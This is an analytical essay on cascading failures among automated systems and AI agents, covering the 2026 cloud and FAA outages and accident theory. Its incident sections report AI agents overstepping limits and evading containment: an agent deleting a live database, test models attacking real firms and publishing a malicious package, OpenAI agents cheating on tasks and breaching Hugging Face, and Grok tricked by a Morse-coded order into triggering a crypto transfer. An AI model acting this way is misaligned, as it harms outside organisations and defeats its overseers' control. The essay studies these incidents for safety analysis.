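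Hewlett Packard Enterprise chief executive Antonio Neri said in AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* that the device involved was not a router. In his view, it had worked as L3Harris configured it, with an unnecessary broadcasting feature switched on. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also blamed the contractor's configuration.

Bedford's and Duffy's accounts both place the first fault in one installation, while in L3Harris's account two devices that worked separately failed together, which is closer to a failure with no faulty component. All three have reasons to prefer their own accounts. L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion from the FAA to maintain the network, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA's findings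 were still preliminary on 2 December, when Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris and the FAA's oversight of it.

### Dependence and reaction

The four outages harmed very many organisations, but most of those organisations did not spread the harm. A system *depends* on a service if it stops working, or works less well, when the service fails. For example, a pharmacy depends on its email service if it can't receive prescriptions when email is down. A system *reacts* if it responds to the failure in a way that leaves other systems worse off than if it had stopped, as when a mail server keeps resending the same message to a failing gateway.

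| Outage | Depended on the service | Reacted to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Signal | AWS's lease program and machine tests |
| Cloudflare | X and thousands of other sites | Customers' rules for blocking bots; repeated logins |
| Microsoft | Hospitals, courts, AI connectors | Microsoft's traffic software; other organisations' mail servers |
| FAA | Airlines and passengers | Network devices that passed on the flood of messages |

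The number of victims is therefore a poor guide to whether a failure will grow. If a provider's fault stops 5,000 customers and none of them affects anyone else, the harm is large but spreads no further. A fault that stops only three systems looks trivial at first, but if each stopped system stops three more, the total will pass 5,000 by the eighth step.

Dependence can have several layers. Signal's users, for example, depend on Signal, which depends on AWS. A small fault can therefore spread widely if it affects something that many services need. Hicks and Collins (2026), in *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, analyse such a case from April 2026, when a local infrastructure problem disrupted Microsoft 365 worldwide. The harm follows existing supply relationships, which a firm could in principle map in advance. Reactions to the failure, however, can affect systems that never used the failed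 service, or return to the provider and make recovery harder.

A customer that only depends on a service can usually resume work once the provider restores it. But if other systems have reacted to the outage, fixing the original fault may not be enough. Queues and repeated requests caused further trouble after AWS had restored the address, Cloudflare the file and Microsoft the first servers. Engineers had to reduce the load or add capacity before the systems could recover.

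Many of the reacting systems belonged to the provider or its contractor, and AWS's engineers could switch off their own safeguards. The clearest examples of a reaction across the boundary between principals are the customers' rules for blocking bots and the world's mail servers, which nobody had the authority to make them all wait. Neither set off a wider cascade in the published accounts. The outages are therefore strong evidence that independently deployed systems share dependencies, but much weaker evidence that faults spread from one principal's system to another's.

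An AI agent that loses its connection to a mailbox might report the error and wait, or it might repeat the request hundreds of times or look for another way in. The reports about the OpenAI and Anthropic connectors mention only errors, so they fit dependence on a failed service.

### The claim about rushed patches

Within days of the Microsoft and FAA failures, JPMorgan, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also reported disruptions. Some people suspected AI was the common cause.

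IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft and the FAA both said they had found no sign of AI involvement. Bedford spoke of "zero evidence of anything AI-related" a day after the ground stop, before investigators knew the cause, but none of the later accounts involves AI. Microsoft said that its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, and according to El Cronista, its final report also ruled out the use of AI tools.

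AI could still have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, argued that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that organisations rush to fix them, sometimes with several updates at once, on systems that cannot cope with so much change. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's disruption. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* relays both officials' remarks from the *Financial Times*. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which may or may not have included patches.

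The volume of patches has grown. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). More patches could cause more outages even if engineers took as much care over each one as before. Suppose one patch in a thousand causes a serious outage. A company that installs 60 patches a month would average one outage about every 17 months, and a company that installs 1,200 would average more than one a month. Less time for testing would make this worse. The Microsoft figure does not show how many of the fixes broke something.

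More direct evidence comes from people close to the affected systems. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers rushed patches had contributed to some of the outages. The executives and officials may well know what happened, but their account reaches us third-hand and does not identify a patch that failed.

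The two largest outages are poor examples of failures caused by rushed security patches. Microsoft's faulty update took weeks to spread and had run for months before it caused trouble, and the company's tests missed the defect because of the hardware they used. The FAA's contractor was replacing a copper line that was due to go out of service, not closing a security hole. AWS and Cloudflare had also suffered huge outages a year earlier for reasons unrelated to rushed security patches. Reporters are also more likely to notice smaller failures after two dramatic ones have made the news, such as United's disruption, which lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights.

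Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that he also linked them to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. Both statements can be true, because the same pressure to hurry could lead separate companies to install separate bad patches, without one outage causing another.

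On current evidence, rushed patches may explain some of the smaller outages, but there is no good reason to blame them for Microsoft's or the FAA's. To test the claim, investigators could compare how many outages began with a security patch, and how long engineers had tested those patches, before and after AI tools became widespread.

If the claim is right, the harm is a structural effect of AI and can happen without a failed delegation to an AI system. For example, a bank asks an AI tool to find flaws in its software, and the tool finds real ones. Attackers may have similar tools, so the bank's engineers install the fixes within hours instead of testing them for two weeks, and one fix stops customers from logging in. The AI tool did what the bank asked, and the engineers' hurry was reasonable. Waiting would have spared the bank some outages, but it would have left the flaws open to attack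 for longer and wouldn't have changed the pressure on other banks. If the bank had told an AI agent to install the fixes and the agent had installed the wrong ones, that would have been a failed delegation.

Companies that have just had an outage are also under pressure to patch quickly. Microsoft now wants urgent security fixes to reach all its systems within an hour, where an earlier fix took five to six days, according to internal memos cited in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*. Faster rollout gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but it also gives engineers less time to notice a faulty fix before it spreads beyond a few machines. Another approach, summarised on Cloudflare's *Bot Management* page, is to build systems so that a flaw does little damage even before anyone patches it.

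## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the systems in those outages were ordinary automation, but by then firms were also giving AI agents access to live databases, money and the open internet. Some of these agents harmed people outside the firm that ran them. No public account yet seems to show a full cascade among independently deployed agents, in which one owner's agent makes a mistake, the mistake causes a second owner's agent to fail, and that failure causes a third. Several incidents contain part of that sequence.

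### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted more than 30 hours and disrupted businesses that relied on PocketOS, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*.

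PocketOS was the principal, and the deletion was the first fault. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume also held the recent backups. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports Crane's explanation that the agent used an access token it had found, and that the company had not realised what the token allowed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* points out that PocketOS had also let the agent work on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Like Knight Capital, the company did not understand what its own system could do. Railway's software worked correctly when it carried out the deletion, because the request was valid.

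Much of this story depends on Crane's post, including the length of the outage and what the agent was supposed to be doing. The deletion itself is better supported, because Railway later discussed the incident publicly and changed its software to prevent a repeat. The weakest evidence is the agent's own explanation, in which it wrote that it had violated "every principle" it was given. A language model asked to explain a disaster will write something plausible, whether or not it describes what led to the deletion. The Verge advises caution about the details for this reason. It also reports that the data was eventually recoverable, whereas IBTimes UK describes the backups as lost.

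The episode fits dependence better than cascading failure, the term IBTimes UK uses. The car rental firms lost a service they needed and were harmed along with PocketOS. Nobody has reported that the firms' systems then caused others to fail.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left the machines online.

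Anthropic was the principal, and the first fault was in the set-up of the exercise. The models then treated real systems as part of the exercise. In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real, but it continued the attack. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped its attack.

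The other breach passed through someone else's automated system. In an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to attack a fictional company. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The hidden code captured the security company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its systems. Claude had not known this company existed, and in its reasoning it treated the scanners that installed the package as scripted parts of the exercise.

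In this incident, one principal's AI system caused another principal's system to do something harmful, and nobody at either firm intended it. But all 15 systems got the package from the registry, and Anthropic reports no case of one passing it on. In branching-process terms, the first generation had up to 15 members, and nobody has reported a second generation. Claude, not the scanner, carried out the further break-in at the security company. Anthropic does not describe the scanner as an AI agent, so it may have been a simple program with a fixed routine.

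### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved many more agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to exchange messages on an improvised board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They obtained limited private data there and also reached other outside systems, including an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

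OpenAI let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the case for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt worked on contract from Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents used the message board over seven days and that 700 joined the attack.

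All of these agents had one principal, OpenAI, but the first fault is hard to trace to any one agent. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and many tried to cheat instead. Hundreds of agents, most of them running on the same model, therefore had the same reason to misbehave at the same time, which is a common-cause failure.

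The agents also influenced one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because its instructions did not seem to cover an attack on an outside company. Another agent then told it to go ahead, setting a six-minute deadline. Some agents also spread a false belief through the board. They had read a public paper about the test and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they had reached it in the intended way, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. In many cases, agents that already had the right answer kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. The false belief spread by copying, as the wrong ferry time did, but here the copying led to a break-in.

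This is probably the best-documented spread of a fault among AI agents outside a planned experiment on such spread. It does not show a fault crossing from one owner's agents to another's, because Hugging Face was a victim and its systems are not reported to have passed the harm on. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is also not a branching ratio. Estimating R would require working out which agents each agent had drawn in, and which would have joined without any message.

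### Grok and Bankrbot

Agents from two firms affected each other directly on the social network X. Bankrbot, from the company Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok issued 17 crypto tokens through Bankrbot in March 2025, and that one reached a market value of $30 million. Bankr's developers then blocked Grok from using their service. The OECD report is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it is weak evidence for whether Grok acted alone or a user had prompted it.

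By May 2026 the two agents were connected again. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, describes how an X user reportedly asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and relay it to Bankrbot. The message was an order to transfer 3 billion tokens, worth about $200,000, and Bankrbot carried it out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives a lower value and reports that about 80% of the money came back.

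This was misuse, because the user set out to trick the agents. But an honest mistake could pass from one firm's agent to the other's in the same way. If Grok misread a question about a transfer and posted it as an order, Bankrbot might carry that out too. It is also unclear who had delegated the wallet to Grok. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely. If xAI did not know about the delegation, it could hardly have set limits on it.

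### A package that did not exist

A clearer accident began in October 2025, when someone added 47 AI-written instruction files to a public software project. Programmers give their AI agents such files, called skills, to show them how to do a job. At least two of the files included instructions to run a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. A language model had apparently made up the name by blending the names of two real packages.

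Eriksen, who works at the security company Aikido, found in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the name appeared in 237 projects by January 2026. He registered it himself, with an empty package, before an attacker could. Registry mirrors and security scanners usually download a new package 60 to 100 times on the first day and far less often after that. This one had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days. Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from AI agents following the faulty instructions.

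If he is right, a mistake in the delegation by one principal, whoever had the files written, made other people's agents try to run something that did not exist. The only harm was some wasted effort. But the evidence has gaps. Twelve downloads could come from a dozen agents, from one agent that kept trying or from curious programmers, and Aikido sells protection against this kind of problem. People also seem to have done most of the copying. About 100 of the 237 projects were direct copies of the original, and one user had put the file into more than 30 projects of their own. One agent's attempt to install the package did not cause another agent to try. The incident therefore mainly resembled a common-cause failure, in which several systems share a flawed part, even though the file reached each project by copying.

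### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, looks like a place where faults could spread easily. Thousands of agents with different owners post there, read one another's posts and exchange tools and instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) warns that these exchanges could affect systems outside the platform.

It is often hard to tell whether an agent or a person is responsible for a post. The agents are not fully autonomous, and *When Agents Talk* cites an estimate that people may influence a majority of the active accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database had let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A strange idea that appears in 50 accounts may therefore have spread from agent to agent, or one person may have posted it from all of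 them.

According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the agents also share a source of instructions, a file that each one fetches from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows as a checklist. The study used archived copies of the platform's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. The measured number of actions fell by 88% after a new limit on what agents could do in their first 24 hours, while a limit on comments had no visible effect. Other events in the same weeks may have contributed to these results. Still, a mistake in the central file could reach every agent within half an hour without any agent passing it to another.

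In the laboratory, agents can also spread ideas without a central file. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. Harmful ideas spread less well, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. An ordinary error, such as a wrong price, might behave differently, because agents can pass it on without being persuaded of anything.

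### What the records can miss

The companies that ran the agents wrote most of what the public knows about the two largest incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found its three breaches, which involved six of the runs. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic later admitted this review had missed a fourth incident. The two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the breaches. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

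Hugging Face noticed that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An accidental cascade would be even harder to recognise, because it might not set off a security alarm. If a pickle firm's agent overpays for jars because a jam maker's agent has made a mistake, the pickle firm may just think that jars have become more expensive.

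Independent investigators have had limited access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour over one week but excluded the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR has since called for investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

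Incident databases add more cases but little detail about causes. The AI Incident Database can list more than one AI system per incident, and a limit of one would hide cascades. Its record of the May 2026 transfer names Grok, Bankrbot and both firms. Such a list shows who was involved, but not which system failed first or whether it caused the others to fail.

Counting records can't measure how common these events are. The AI Incident Database files Anthropic's disclosure under at least two numbers, one for the package, dated to the day of the disclosure, and one for the model that scanned 9,000 targets. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) combines the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches, and its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers Anthropic's again. The OECD's monitor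 also includes a study of shopping agents in a simulated marketplace, which *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) labels a hazard because no harm had occurred.

Press coverage can also obscure the causes. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents caused by different failures. For example, OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, while Anthropic had accidentally connected its models to the internet.

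### What a clean case would have to show

Each of the main incidents lacks at least one part of a cascade among independently deployed agents.

| Incident | Did agents of different owners affect each other? | Was the first fault an accident? | Did the failure spread again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No, only one agent took part | Yes | Not as far as anyone has reported |
| Anthropic's package | Other owners' automatic systems ran it, perhaps none of them AI agents | Yes, in the test set-up | Not as far as anyone has reported |
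| Hugging Face | No, all the agents were OpenAI's | Yes, OpenAI did not intend the attack | Yes, among OpenAI's agents |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Yes | No, a user tricked them | Not as far as anyone has reported |
| Invented package name | Probably | Yes | Mainly through people copying files |

The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that such cascades are rare. Reid and colleagues report that agents are only beginning to deal with agents from other organisations, so there have been few opportunities for a cascade, and a small one could easily be missing from the records.

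To document a cascade among the food makers' purchasing agents, an investigator would first need to show that the jam maker's agent ordered 400 pallets by mistake and that nobody had tricked it. The investigator would also need to confirm from the pickle firm's records that its agent saw the resulting delays before it bought half a year's supply. Even then, both agents might have over-ordered because they run on the same model and share that tendency. Rerunning the pickle firm's agent with normal delivery times, as in the laboratory, would help to determine whether the delays caused its order. The same test on the sauce maker's agent would show whether the failure had spread a second time.

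No single company could do all of this. The wholesaler has everyone's orders but not the agents' instructions or reasoning, and each food maker has those only for its own agent. The three firms would have to keep detailed logs and share them, possibly with a competitor that wants compensation.

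## Is a cascade an accident or a structural failure?

Suppose the food makers did share their logs, and an investigator confirmed every step from the jam maker's mistaken order for 400 pallets to the sauce maker's useless jars. Two readers could accept this account and still disagree about what kind of failure it was. One might say the jam maker had an accident that harmed its neighbours. The other might say the jar market was going to break down sooner or later, and the jam maker happened to fail first.

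### The case for an accident

All three agents behaved in ways their firms did not intend, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by an accident. The jam maker wanted 400 cases, the pickle firm did not want more jars than it could store, and the sauce maker did not want jars that didn't fit its machine. On this view, a cascade is a series of accidents, each of which helped cause the next.

Repairing the jam maker's delegation would also have prevented the event. Thin stocks and missing order limits had existed for months without harm. People usually look for the cause of an event in whatever changed, and the change that week was one order. A fire investigator blames the pan left on the stove and not the oxygen in the kitchen, although the fire needed both. The fire is still an accident if it spreads to the flat upstairs.

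This answer is also easy to act on. After Knight Capital's losses in 2012, any broker could check its own servers for old code without needing anyone else's consent.

### The case for a structural failure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who look only for accidents or misuse tend to stop at one step of a much longer causal chain. In the jar market, the wholesalers might have kept little stock because storage costs money, and the food makers might have handed their buying to fast agents because their rivals had. Because of those conditions, one firm's oversized order caused trouble for three firms. In a market with full warehouses, the same mistake would have cost the jam maker some storage rent.

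One of their illustrations is the outbreak of the First World War. According to a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to it even though the trains ran as intended, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the mechanism resembles a cascade in one respect: the links between the parts left little room for a small response to a small disturbance.

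Their test is to imagine that one actor had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely, the accident perspective fits. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the explanation is structural. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

Suppose 200 independently deployed AI agents operate in a market so tightly stocked that any serious fault starts a cascade. Each agent has a 1% chance per year of producing such a fault, and the faults occur independently. The chance that no agent produces one in a given year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%, so the chance of at least one cascade is 86.6%.

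| Change | Chance of at least one trigger in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 86.6% |
| One deployment becomes perfect | 86.5% |
| 100 deployments become perfect | 63.4% |
| All 200 halve their chance of a fault | 63.3% |
| All 200 cut it to a tenth | 18.1% |

The first two rows differ so little partly because the risk is already close to certainty. The expected number of triggers is a fairer measure, but it falls by only half of one percent, from 2 a year to 1.99.

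Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count incentives as part of structure, and these may explain why each agent's chance of a fault is as high as 1%. Suppose a year with a cascade costs each of the 200 firms $100,000, and a firm could make its agent perfect for $10,000. A firm that paid would reduce the expected losses of all 200 firms by about $27,000 in total, but its own by only about $135. Unless the firm has other reasons to fear a fault, it will not pay. If all 200 firms paid, they would spend $2 million and save about $17 million. A manager who declines to spend the money is neither careless nor malicious, and replacing them would change very little.

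### The event and the risk

The two answers are largely compatible. The accident answer is about one event, the jar shortage that began with the order for 400 pallets, while the structural answer is about the chance of such events in a market like this one. Suppose the jam maker is one of the 200 firms, and an engineer repairs its agent the day before the mistake. The repair prevents that shortage, but there is still an 86.5% chance that another firm's agent will start a cascade in the same year.

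*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives a reason to expect this overlap. It treats structure mainly as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so "structural risks" are not a fixed list of events. In its version of the avalanche, many hikers might set off the snow, so preventing the disaster by controlling hikers would mean stopping every one of them, and it may be easier to choose less steep trails.

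It therefore makes sense to ask how much structural causes contributed to a particular cascade, or whether changing the firms' incentives would reduce the risk more than testing their agents would, but not what share of cascades is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone still allow people to define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided they say so and accept that its boundaries will be vague.

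They also describe cases that involve neither incompetence nor ill will, such as competitors who gradually hand more control to AI systems because refusing would leave them behind. These cases are structural but aren't accidents. The jar shortage in which five sensible agents each ordered a little extra belongs with them, because no delegation was faulty. A cascade that starts with a fault can be both an accident and a product of the structure, but an accident can't explain a failure that involved no fault.

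### When one actor does make a difference

The result of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test depends on how the risk is distributed, and the 200 agents share it evenly. If 199 of them instead each had a 0.01% chance of a serious fault per year, and one badly configured agent had a 50% chance, the chance of at least one trigger would be 51%. Repairing the bad agent would lower it to 2%. By the same test, this risk would come mainly from one actor, even though the agents, the market and the resulting cascade could look the same as before.

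The number of participants also matters. With five food makers and a 1% chance each, making one agent perfect lowers the risk from 4.9% to 3.9%. That drop of a fifth is too large to call "about the same", but most of the risk remains. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no threshold, and their test seems to work better as a scale than as a way to sort failures into two kinds.

One actor can also be important without making the first mistake. In Russo's example of a large code change linked to nine small ones, removing the large one stops any fault from spreading between the changes, wherever the fault began. Similarly, a wholesaler in the jar market that refused to sell any customer more than ten pallets a week could prevent most of the cascades that its customers' agents might start, even though none of its own systems had gone wrong.

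Whether the risk is structural depends largely on who counts as the single actor. If all 200 firms rent their agents from one software company, and the company cuts each agent's chance of a fault from 1% to 0.1%, the yearly risk falls from 86.6% to 18.1%. The risk is structural for each food maker, which can do little alone to change it, but for the software company it is an ordinary product-quality problem. This arrangement is realistic, since many AI agents share a few underlying language models. But nobody has published fault rates for agents with different owners, so it is impossible to tell whether real markets look more like 200 equally reliable agents or one bad agent and 199 good ones.

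### What accident researchers disagree about

Sociologists and engineers had a similar argument long before AI agents existed. It began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, from which Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, four things failed at the plant. Three had failed before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. A newcomer who arrived about two hours in had the insight that saved the rest of the core.

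Perrow distinguishes a *component-failure accident*, in which a part breaks, from a *system accident*, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. A system accident requires both *interactive complexity*, where parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and *tight coupling*, where there is little slack or time to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When one part gives way, others fail too, but engineers can readily understand why.

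The dam shows that a cascade need not be a system accident. The jar shortage is similar, because each step follows from the one before in a way any buyer would recognise. Under Perrow's theory, it would be a component-failure accident, a type he considers far more common than system accidents and, in principle, preventable. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 looks more like Three Mile Island, because the defective update did serious harm only when combined with a routine switch and two other problems.

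In the purest system accidents, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. The accident comes from the system's design, and Perrow calls it "normal" because it will happen eventually, however rarely. This is close to a structural failure, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe put more weight on incentives. Perrow's purest cases occur without any pressure to produce more or faster, though such pressure causes more small failures and so gives them more chances to interact.

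His theory also applies to groups of organisations. After dioxins contaminated a government building in Binghamton, New York, public and private bodies fought over the cause, the danger and the clean-up. The contamination was a simple component failure, but the relationships between these bodies were so complicated that the response failed in a separate cascade. Independently deployed AI agents form such a group, and the firms behind them may have even less practice in working together.

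*Accidents, Normal* also gives a reason to distrust a simple verdict of accident. Investigators tend to blame the lowest-level operators first, because the remedy is then better training rather than a costly redesign. They may also stop once they find two suspicious conditions at the site, without checking how many other sites had the same conditions and no accident. In the jar market, an investigator who found that the jam maker's agent confused cases with pallets would need to know how often other firms' agents had done the same without emptying a warehouse. If that happened every month, the mistake alone would not explain the shortage.

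Researchers who studied *high-reliability organisations* were more hopeful. They looked at air traffic control, aircraft carriers, electricity networks and firefighting teams, which do dangerous work with few disasters, and credited training, learning from mistakes and a commitment to safety at every level for this record. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system, and found that Perrow's fitted better. Critch and Krueger apply the same disagreement to AI without settling it. If AI turns the world into one complex and tightly coupled system, Perrow's theory implies that people should expect catastrophic failures by default. The high-reliability research suggests that good management can keep a hazardous system running for decades without an incident.

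Both could be right, because every firm can have an excellent record while the market still has a cascade every few years. In the example of the 200 agents, if every firm became ten times as careful, each could expect to run its agent for a thousand years before causing a serious fault, which would satisfy any reasonable inspector. The market would still have an 18.1% chance of a trigger in any one year and an 86.5% chance over ten years.

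Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides and argue that the organisations in the hopeful studies were safe largely because they were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The studies therefore give little guidance for tightly coupled systems. Safety was also the main purpose of most of the organisations, whereas the main purpose of a business such as a jam maker is to sell its products.

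In their view, Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, such as backup devices, which adds complexity. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Engineers also don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship.

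In the example of the 200 agents, looser links would reduce the risk from every trigger at once. If the wholesalers held enough spare stock that only one serious fault in twenty started a cascade, the yearly risk of a cascade would fall from 86.6% to 9.5%, even if no firm became more careful. But spare stock costs money. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that designers choose tight coupling because it often makes a system more efficient or more capable, and engineers alone can't decide how much risk to accept in return.

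Leveson's view that an accident needs no failed component fits how safety engineers use the word, which is for roughly any loss that nobody planned or wanted. They would call even the faultless jar shortage an accident, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would not unless some AI system had behaved in an unintended way. These different definitions may explain some of the disagreement about cascades. Leveson's point also matters when there is a first fault, because an investigator who has found the jam maker's error may stop looking and miss that the other agents were following reasonable instructions that become dangerous when stocks run low.

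### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

David Krueger, who devised the labels for delegation with Critch, dislikes the word "accident" for another reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that talk of "accident risk" absolves the people who develop and deploy a technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" is no better, because it suggests that somebody intended harm. He was writing about the risk of human extinction, most of which he considers structural, as with climate change. Without regulation, he expects companies to deploy AI negligently and leave others to bear much of the harm. He later added that he objects less to either word than to dividing all risks between the two.

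Rohin Shah, who led the Google DeepMind paper that separates misalignment from mistakes, replied that calling something an accident can still leave someone to blame. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He agreed that outside the deployment of products, "accident" does suggest that nobody is to blame. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes cited President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame.

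Krueger called Shah's argument a good point and accepted that there might be rhetorical reasons to avoid the word "structural". But he still thought the word often described reality better. He worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Shah's argument about the word "accident" is stronger, at least for cascades that start with a commercial product. The official reports on Knight and Citigroup describe unintended events and still hold the firms responsible. But Krueger's worry about remedies still applies. A fine may make one firm more careful, but if that firm is one of 200 equal risks in the market, the total danger would barely fall.

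A finer scale of responsibility helps separate the two issues. In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, Krueger listed five grades he had come across in law, and the jam maker's order could fall under any of them.

| Grade | Meaning | How the jam maker might have come to order 400 pallets |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The harm was the aim | It wanted to leave its rivals without jars |
| Oblique intent | The harm was a known side effect | It wanted the jars for itself and knew that its rivals would run out |
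| Recklessness | There was a known chance of harm | It knew that its agent sometimes confused cases with pallets |
| Negligence | The firm should have known of the chance | It never tested how its agent handled units |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the firm to know | A wholesaler changed the units on its order form overnight |

In the last three rows, the agent does something the firm did not intend, so all three are accidents in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, but only the last is an accident on the legal scale. Krueger's complaint is largely that people use "accident" in the broad sense but understand it in the narrow one.

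The scale is harder to apply to harm further from the first fault. A careful jam maker should foresee that a wrong order might waste its own money and perhaps delay other customers. It could hardly foresee that a sauce maker would buy jars of the wrong shape. The jam maker might therefore be negligent about the order but blameless for much of what followed. The pickle firm, which never set an upper limit, might be partly responsible for its own losses.

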